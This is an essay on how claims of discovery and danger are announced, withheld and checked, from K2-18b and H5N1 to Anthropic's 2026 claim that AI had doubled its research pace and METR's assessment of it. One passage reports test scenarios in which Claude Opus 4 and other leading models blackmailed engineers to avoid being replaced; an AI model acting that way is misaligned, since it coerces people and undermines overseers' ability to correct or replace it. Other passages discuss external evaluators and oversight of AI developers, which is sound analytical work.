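K2-18b is a planet 124 light years away and 8.6 times as massive as Earth. When it passes in front of its star, each gas in its atmosphere absorbs particular wavelengths of the starlight. In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025) reported evidence "at 3-σ significance" for dimethyl sulfide (DMS), dimethyl disulfide (DMDS) or both, based on one such transit observed with the James Webb Space Telescope. They said that more observations were necessary. On Earth, DMS comes mostly from microbes in the sea.

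The claim became stronger as it spread. The paper's main finding was about two gases, but the University of Cambridge's press release of April 2025, *Strongest hints yet of biological activity outside the solar system*, focused on biology. It included proper warnings from Nikku Madhusudhan, who led the work, that unknown chemistry might explain the result and that he wasn't yet claiming a discovery. But he also said that an ocean world "teeming with life" fitted the data best. Sobhan (2025) reported the story for the German broadcaster DW in *Strongest sign yet of possible life beyond Earth*. Varsity, the university's student newspaper, equated three sigma with about "99.7% certainty" in *Cambridge researchers find ‘strongest evidence yet’ of life on distant exoplanet*.

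A three-sigma result means that if there were nothing to find, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 0.3 per cent of the time. It doesn't give the probability that the gas is present, which also depends on how likely the gas was in the first place. The press release made it easy to confuse the two by giving 0.3 per cent as the probability that the observations "occurred by chance".

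The statisticians Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger showed in 2001 how much such a result can usually contribute. If *p* is the probability of getting a pattern this strong by chance, then under fairly general assumptions the likelihood ratio is at most:

*−1 / (e × p × ln p)*

For a *p* of 0.003, this comes to about 21. If one planet in 100 of this kind has detectable DMS, the odds rise from 1:99 to at most 21:99, a probability of less than 18 per cent. This is only the probability that the gas is there, not that something living made it. Astronomy's *K2-18 b could have dimethyl sulfide in its air* pointed out that radio astronomers had found DMS in the gas and dust between stars, where nothing lives. Madhusudhan and colleagues argued that known non-biological processes couldn't produce as much DMS as they had measured.

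Other astronomers soon questioned the three-sigma result itself. According to *Are there Spectral Features in the MIRI/LRS Transmission Spectrum of K2-18b?* (2025), the Cambridge team's main model left out other molecules that might have produced the same features, which made DMS seem more necessary to explain the data than it was. Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and Radica (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, reprocessed all the telescope's data on the planet with three different sets of software and found no statistically significant sign of either gas. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) attributed the apparent signal to instrument noise and found that the result depended on how astronomers grouped neighbouring wavelengths before analysing them. With the paper's preferred grouping, 87.5 per cent of its analyses did not favour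 the gases.

The two sides also disagreed about how much more observation was needed. According to the press release, another 16 to 24 hours, or three to four transits at nearly six hours each, might be enough to reach five sigma, the usual standard for a discovery. Luque and colleagues estimated that reaching even three sigma would take about 25 transits. That would require more than two years, because the planet passes in front of its star every 33 days.

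The dispute continued into 2026. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) explained the observations without DMS or an ocean, while *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) defended the ocean hypothesis. The claim was never above level 1 on the CoLD scale, and the reanalyses cast doubt even on that. An accurate announcement would have been "Level 1 of 7, if other teams can confirm it."

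### No such scale for AI

AI developers have no widely used equivalent of either scale. The levels in their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", describe how dangerous an ability would be. They correspond to *Q* and leave out *δ*, so ChatGPT agent's "High" rating didn't show how sure OpenAI was. The "levels of AGI" that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 grade a system's performance and generality, not the strength of the evidence for them. The closest equivalent is probably STREAM, a checklist that AI and biosecurity researchers published in 2025. It covers what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests, such as how they graded the answers and what human scores they compared them with. A reader can use it to judge whether a report is complete, but not how probable its conclusion is.

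If the CoLD scale were copied for AI, a claim that a model is dangerous may stay at level 1 simply because the developer has stopped testing, and "level 1" would make the model sound safe. Astrobiologists don't have this problem, because people can safely assume that a claim about life on another planet is probably wrong if it stays at level 1.

### Before or after review

BLC1 showed how hard it is to keep a signal out of the news until it has been checked. The Guardian reported the signal, apparently from the nearest star, in December 2020, ten months before the people checking it published anything that others could examine. The leak did little lasting harm, mainly because the team had never claimed to have found aliens and so had nothing to retract when the explanation arrived. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026) treats BLC1 as an ordinary case of human interference.

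Peer review doesn't prevent the opposite problem. In August 1996 NASA scientists led by David McKay reported possible traces of ancient life in ALH84001, a meteorite from Mars found in Antarctica. The journal Science had already reviewed and accepted their paper. The news leaked, so NASA held its press conference more than a week before the publication date, and President Bill Clinton spoke about the discovery on the White House lawn the same day. NASA did very well to invite a sceptic, the palaeontologist William Schopf, to explain at the press conference why he thought the evidence fell short.

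The scientists had conceded that each feature of the rock could have a non-biological cause, but argued that together they pointed to life. That argument is strong only if the features are independent. Other researchers then showed how non-biological processes could have produced all of them, and most scientists now think the features are probably not signs of life. Green and colleagues place the original claim at level 3 of the CoLD scale. They regret that people remember it as a refuted claim, since scientists learned a lot from the dispute about what would count as evidence. Reviewers can check a paper's methods and reasoning, but they can't test every alternative explanation that hundreds of rivals will think of once the paper is out.

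### How much to withhold

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and the experiments suggested that it might be able to start a pandemic. In December a board of biosecurity experts that advises the US government recommended that Science and Nature publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

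The board feared that the details could help a terrorist, or lead to an accident in a less careful laboratory. The researchers replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry, and that other scientists couldn't check a result without its methods. The obvious compromise was to give the details only to people who needed them, but nobody managed to set up a way to do this in time, partly because of export and freedom-of-information laws. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing everything after a delay. The following month the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

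Fouchier had described his virus as one of the most dangerous that anyone could make, but the ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. This was not clear from the early coverage and became clear only in the revised papers, though it could have been disclosed without revealing any of the method. A claimant who has to withhold the method can still publish how severe the effect was, how often it occurred and what the experiment did not show.

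### What happens to those who report

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a coronavirus variant with unusually many mutations, which scientists there and in Botswana had found by sequencing samples. WHO named it Omicron two days later. That same day Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon introduced restrictions too. The South African government said the bans punished the country for its skill in sequencing. The bans also threatened its supply of sequencing chemicals.

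Omicron was already present in countries that imposed the bans. Dutch health officials found it in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. A country may be the first to report a variant only because it was looking hardest. The bans may have given other governments a little more time, but they also showed every health ministry that it could expect a travel ban after announcing a variant promptly and honestly.

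Something similar happened to Anthropic in May 2025, with much less at stake. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional test scenario in which the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and often tried to blackmail one of them. Headlines presented this as a defect of Claude. A month later Anthropic published a similar test of 16 models, and leading ones from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek also resorted to blackmail in most trials. Those companies had avoided the bad publicity because they hadn't published such a test.

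### AI announcements

A developer normally announces what a model can do in a system card, published on the day the model goes on sale. The card also contains the evidence for those claims, and journalists have to write about a document of perhaps 200 pages before any outside expert has read it through. Sometimes the evidence is published after the release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter document of the same kind, about three weeks later.

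System cards are often more candid than the press release about K2-18b. They report embarrassing results and disclose uncertainty about thresholds. But they mostly omit material that others could use to check them, because publishing biological test questions or attack code could help an attacker. AI developers can share these details only with vetted outsiders, such as government institutes and METR, which flu researchers couldn't arrange to do in 2012. This outside checking happens only when the developer agrees to it.

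Withholding evidence can prevent outsiders from checking a claim. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Security researchers complained that the report contained none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that companies usually publish so that others can look for the same attackers. Without these, outsiders couldn't confirm the 80 to 90 per cent figure or search their own systems. Anthropic had also written in the report that the AI made thousands of requests per second. Within a day or so it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and marked the change. The correction was prompt and clear, as the SETI rules would require, but the original figure was wrong by a factor of hundreds,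 and readers couldn't have discovered this from the report.

Anthropic used a better method in April 2026 when it announced its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the security flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its report. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but it is practically impossible to write a different document that produces the same code. Once the software's makers have repaired a flaw and Anthropic has released its report, anyone can check that the report existed in April, though this doesn't prove that the report was right.

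### Is the danger a sales pitch?

Since at least February 2019, people have accused AI companies of calling their products dangerous as a form of advertising. That month, OpenAI announced that GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt, might be misused to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate people. The company released only a small version. Journalists wrote headlines calling the model too dangerous to release, and many researchers thought OpenAI was looking for attention.

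The evidence over the next nine months mostly favoured the critics. Two graduate students built a copy of the full model that August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released steadily larger versions, and then the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI had been less certain than the headlines suggested, calling its decision an experiment and saying it wasn't sure the decision was right. Its general worry also proved justified, as by 2024 it was closing the accounts of groups that used its much better models to write covert propaganda.

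Mythos Preview drew the same charge. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and critics pointed out that human experts had checked only 198 of the reports. Some suspected that Anthropic had restricted the model because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing, though his own company had faced the same accusation over GPT-2. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the announced flaws, and they spotted several. That result weakens the claim that only Mythos could recognise these flaws, but it is weaker evidence that a small model could have found them among millions of lines of mostly harmless code.

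Motive can't settle whether the claim is true, because a company that profits from sounding dangerous would announce a danger whether or not it existed. The announcement alone therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Better evidence comes from results that would have been different if the claim were false, and there is some for Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single release after using the model to look for them. UK AISI found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute added that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

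These results support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, but they don't establish that a general release would have been a disaster. Within weeks AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale with safeguards, could complete the same attack. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had made up the ability, but also less clear how much protection came from restricting Mythos Preview's release.

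The GPT-2 and Mythos Preview announcements differed mainly in what the companies claimed. OpenAI made a forecast about how people would behave, which nobody could test without releasing the model. Anthropic's main claim concerned flaws in particular programs, and the programs' maintainers could confirm or reject each one. Such a claim is easier to believe, even from a company with something to sell, because the company knows that outsiders will find out if it is wrong. Legal liability can have a similar effect. A company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks lawsuits and fines, whereas the author of an exaggerated blog post seldom faces serious consequences.

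## A full case: Anthropic's 2026 claim about AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, Anthropic made a claim about dangerous capabilities in a securities filing. It told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had defined the threshold months earlier, and METR had just spent eleven weeks inside the company studying the same question. But most of the evidence is secret, and Anthropic based the claim on what it expected to happen.

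### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has this threshold because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger in its policy arrive very quickly. Either of two things would meet it. One is models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, which the November claim concerns, is "dramatic acceleration". It has two conditions:

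1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. More staff, more computing power and general gains in productivity don't count.

The baseline is the rate of progress Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Doubling it means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year, the same as two baseline years.

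Anthropic warns that this is not the same as doubling its researchers' productivity, and the difference is large. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45*

If researchers get twice as much done with the same computing power for experiments, software improves about 1.46 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, half of the progress comes from bigger training runs, and that half doesn't speed up, so overall progress is only about 1.23 times as fast. To double the overall pace, software would have to improve three times as fast, and by this formula the researchers would have to be more than seven times as productive.

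Figures for how much AI helps Anthropic's staff therefore usually measure something other than the speed of progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that the company's researchers were already more than twice as productive, because they were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical of a fourfold figure, which would mean that AI was as valuable to Anthropic as getting four hours of work from every technical employee for each hour they worked. Even a fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast in the example above.

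### How the wording changed

Before 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later explained that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, in April, settled on the rate of progress. Anthropic called this a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, but it raised the threshold considerably for anyone who had thought the sentence meant productivity.

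Versions 3.2 and 3.3 changed other parts of the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, replaced the fixed baseline of 2018 to 2024 with one that depends on when AI's contribution to research became significant. An outsider could have worked out the rate of progress for the old baseline, but the new one requires someone to judge when that change happened. Anthropic is in the best position to make that judgement and also has the most at stake in it.

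Still, the definition was in place a month before METR started work and four months before Anthropic made its claim, so nobody wrote it to fit the result.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves and its own chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic doesn't promise to do this unilaterally, but it plans to do ambitious security research and to use AI to search records of all its critical development work for signs of trouble. If it has a model at this level, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay development until it can make this argument. Several companies are close behind one another, so Anthropic is unlikely to have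 such evidence.

### From February to November

On 10 February Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was still below the older, entry-level threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to show. Its first risk report, later that month, rated the risk of such a model causing a catastrophe by automating research as "very low". By then the models had reached the top of most tests of independent work, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR described in its May review.

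METR thought the survey was very weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had answered no, as many as one in six of the company's staff might have disagreed. More importantly, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced anyone.

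METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and because nobody had reported the model automating any important field since its release.

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page account of the position on 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) said the report disclosed a model more capable than any Anthropic had released. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its best tests could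 no longer distinguish between strong models.

On the threshold, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

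Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, and its suspicion that the estimate was too high gave it some reason to write "not yet". But a reader would have assumed the figure was well below 2, perhaps 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic couldn't have needed to keep the estimate secret, because it had the right to remove confidential information from METR's review and the 1.97 still appeared there in November.

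In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

Anthropic's statements changed quickly in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that the card for a Haiku model later estimated it at about 1.7. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November with new text about AI safety. In the amended version, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and eight days later it said it had done so.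 Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes both filings and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out between them.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic's log of policy updates | Opus 4.6 is below the older threshold, but this is harder to show |
| 14 August | Risk report, public version | Research is significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
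| 14 August | Risk report, private version | The best estimate is just below 2; more than 2 is plausible |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic may be about to meet it |
| 5 November | METR's review and assessment | Progress is about twice as fast; the July models may already have crossed |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
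| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, judging by what it expects |

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power, staff numbers, use of AI and the performance of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these details and adds that METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly for analysing data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

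The main measurement uses a capability index. Any single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. In an index of this type, each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

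*1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Researchers find the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the scores together. They can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. They can also plot capability against time and measure the slope.

METR found that the slope of Anthropic's version of Epoch's index has been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15.

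The interval covers only statistical error. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, which gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was. Alternatively, it suggested, other companies may have tuned their models for benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case 1.4 would be the misleading number.

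Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear right answers. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in late 2025, but thought other factors had probably contributed to it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

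### Had the pace already doubled?

The threshold contains a number, so it is unusually easy to compare with evidence. The estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold of 2, and the interval extends well to either side. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is between 40 and 55 per cent, before allowing for doubts about the method.

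People who agreed on the evidence could therefore disagree about the answer, and they did. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Anthropic, which had seen everything, declined to say that it had observed a doubling. It is odd for a company to make a weaker claim about its own product than an outsider does.

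The threshold also concerns capabilities as a whole, whereas METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade, which is a reason to doubt that the threshold was met. However, METR's choice of baseline may make its estimated ratio too low. If AI was already helping noticeably with research in 2025, progress in METR's baseline period was faster than the policy's baseline should be, and the true ratio is higher.

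The condition on causes is much easier to meet, because it requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible. It could be met even if METR's guess of 80 per cent is badly wrong.

### Simpler explanations

The graph might show one big jump instead of a lasting change of pace. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the previous trend in April. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that jump, notes that Anthropic attributed it to human work and would not give details. METR considered whether a jump alone could explain the later data and rejected the idea. But dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well, which would still be a marked acceleration, though not a doubling.

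The evidence for an acceleration depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from the step at Mythos. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the unreleased models may not all be separate evidence, because two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay suspects that they are different versions of the same underlying models.

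Tadepalli instead attributes part of the speed-up to increased computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company also buys more computing power to test them. By his calculation, allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out the growth in computing power for training, which is a separate use.

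This is a good objection to the 80 per cent figure, but it weakens Anthropic's claim less, because a share a little under half would still be substantial. And if the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for that part as well. The argument matters more for predicting what happens next, because a company can't keep increasing its spending on computers at the same rate for ever.

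METR also looked for reasons the acceleration might soon stop and found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

An index can also miss progress, because once models get nearly everything right, further improvement hardly shows in their scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's next update on public models, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". If too few tests are still hard enough to show improvement, the next estimate of the pace will be less reliable than this one, whether it is above or below 2.

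### How independent was the confirmation?

METR brought different people and, apart from its free use of models, different interests. According to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected to find much. Mowshowitz also recalls that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A result is somewhat more believable when it contradicts the investigators' expectations.

METR's analysis, however, relied on Anthropic's own index, its scores for unreleased models and its employees' answers. If Anthropic had trained its recent models in a way that raised benchmark scores without making them much better at research, the company's estimate and METR's would both be too high. The figure of 1.4 for all developers depends least on Anthropic's data, and it supports an acceleration but not a doubling. METR's work is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic interpreted its data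 honestly than that the data measure the right thing.

The terms of METR's work had improved by then. In a shorter review published on 20 October, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers when this had happened and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

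In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence is not necessarily conclusive, since METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together.

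Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if the danger is that AI research will go too fast, a detailed account of how one company sped it up could make the danger worse. But a company would also want to hide such details from competitors for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell how much of the material each reason applies to.

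Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of the assessment, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full version. That would meet Anthropic's stated concern, because Congress is not developing a rival model. Anthropic could also have let METR publish more summary numbers, such as ratios and margins of error, which would help readers a good deal but rivals very little.

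### Expecting a doubling

In the second amendment, Anthropic said it had based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The case for counting expectations is that observation comes late. It takes about a year of data to show that a year brought two years' progress, and by then the next year's progress may be faster still. METR calls the threshold an early warning, which suggests the same purpose. Health officials using Annex 2 likewise consider the risk of international spread as well as spread that has already happened.

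The claim also needs less evidence to justify it. If the ratio is already near 1.9, if AI is causing much of the increase, and if nothing obvious will stop that increase, the ratio will more likely than not exceed 2 within a year. So Anthropic's claim, as stated, is probably true.

But the quoted determination gives neither a date nor a probability, so outsiders can't hold Anthropic to it. "Expect" could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent, and the doubling could be due next month or in 2028. If the pace is 1.7 times the baseline in November 2027, Anthropic could call the determination a false alarm or say it had meant a later year. Outsiders could hold it to the prediction if it had written, for example, that it was 80 per cent sure the ratio would be above 2 by the middle of 2027.

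Basing its claim on an expected doubling also let Anthropic report the threshold as met without correcting its August statement, "not yet by a factor of 2". If it had said that it had now observed a doubling, readers would have asked when the doubling began, and METR had just published its view that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the wording for this reason.

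The wording may also affect outside review. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full review only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. In the system card of 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner is right that this can be consistent with the filing, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But read literally, the two documents together mean that Anthropic has met the threshold without having any model that triggers the review.

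The review would be worth having because the reviewers would see nearly everything and could publish anything that wasn't confidential. Anthropic could withhold from them only what it legally had to. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. The oversight trust could still request a review, although Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not do so in August.

### Telling investors first

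Anthropic had no legal duty to report the finding to a safety agency, but securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose important risks, so the clearest public statement of the finding appeared in a document for investors. The regulator that received the document doesn't judge such claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, carries the standard warning that no regulatory body has ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus.

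The setting makes the claim somewhat more credible. The US law that protects companies from investor lawsuits over honest forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic's lawyers will have read the sentence carefully. But a forecast without a date is still hard to prove wrong in court.

Anthropic has a financial interest in making the claim. In the third amendment to its prospectus, it offered about 801 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, to raise $56 billion to $63 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original prospectus as presenting "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, Anthropic is asking investors to pay for the same development that its safety policy treats as a danger. Announcing that this development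 has nearly arrived might frighten regulators, but it would please many shareholders. The claim deserves belief mainly because of METR's work, which Anthropic allowed but did not write.

The news coverage left out some of METR's caution. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks. EconoTimes put the uncertainty just under its headline. Anthropic made the story harder to follow by stating, within two days and in separate documents for different readers, that its newest model had not met the threshold and that the company had. It could have explained the difference by including the same paragraph in both documents, saying that the observed pace was close to double, that it was unsure whether it had passed the threshold, and that it expected to be past it soon.

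## What standards should govern a lab's claim

No law requires a developer to say promptly whether its model has crossed a capability threshold and how sure the developer is, so Anthropic could tell investors one thing and readers of its system card another. People who want stricter rules disagree about who should hear a claim first, who should check it and what should happen next.

### Who hears and who checks

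David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, would leave safety to the companies. In a September 2026 CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Better arguments for company discretion are that a developer knows its own model best and can replace a bad test overnight, while a statute might keep the same test in force for years. Competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had swayed them. He finds that after a few such conversations the other companies take much more interest in the practice.

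Even Amodei doesn't think this is enough. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies' statements about risk are too general to verify or disprove. A company could publish a long report every few months without making any claim that later events might contradict.

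A confidential notice to the government would at least reach someone with the power to act. O'Brien and colleagues' clearing house would work this way. Wasil and colleagues would also have officials write response plans in advance, with "triggers" that put them into effect, and hold regular drills. They want officials to prepare for plausible dangers without waiting for certainty. In its comments on the US AI Action Plan, METR suggested that the government prepare to require reports of training runs above a certain scale. Early notice would let the government warn banks or hospitals before attackers heard anything. But if officials read a notice and did nothing, nobody outside would find out.

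*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders, including governments, universities and civil society, should help set the thresholds as well as test against them. Regulators don't let food and drug companies be the only judges of their own products, and Newman and colleagues see little reason to make an exception for AI. They are wary of calling the industry's joint initiatives independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

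Testing only the finished model would miss a lot. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such a test could not have caught the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo favours embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

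Evaluators disagree about what to do once they are inside a company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and report the result publicly. Cotra thinks the claims aren't yet good enough for that. She would have evaluators investigate the main risk questions themselves and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that readers can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a company could choose a friendly evaluator and publish its approval. Apollo's method suits numerical thresholds, but Cotra's is a better fit when nobody has defined the danger well.

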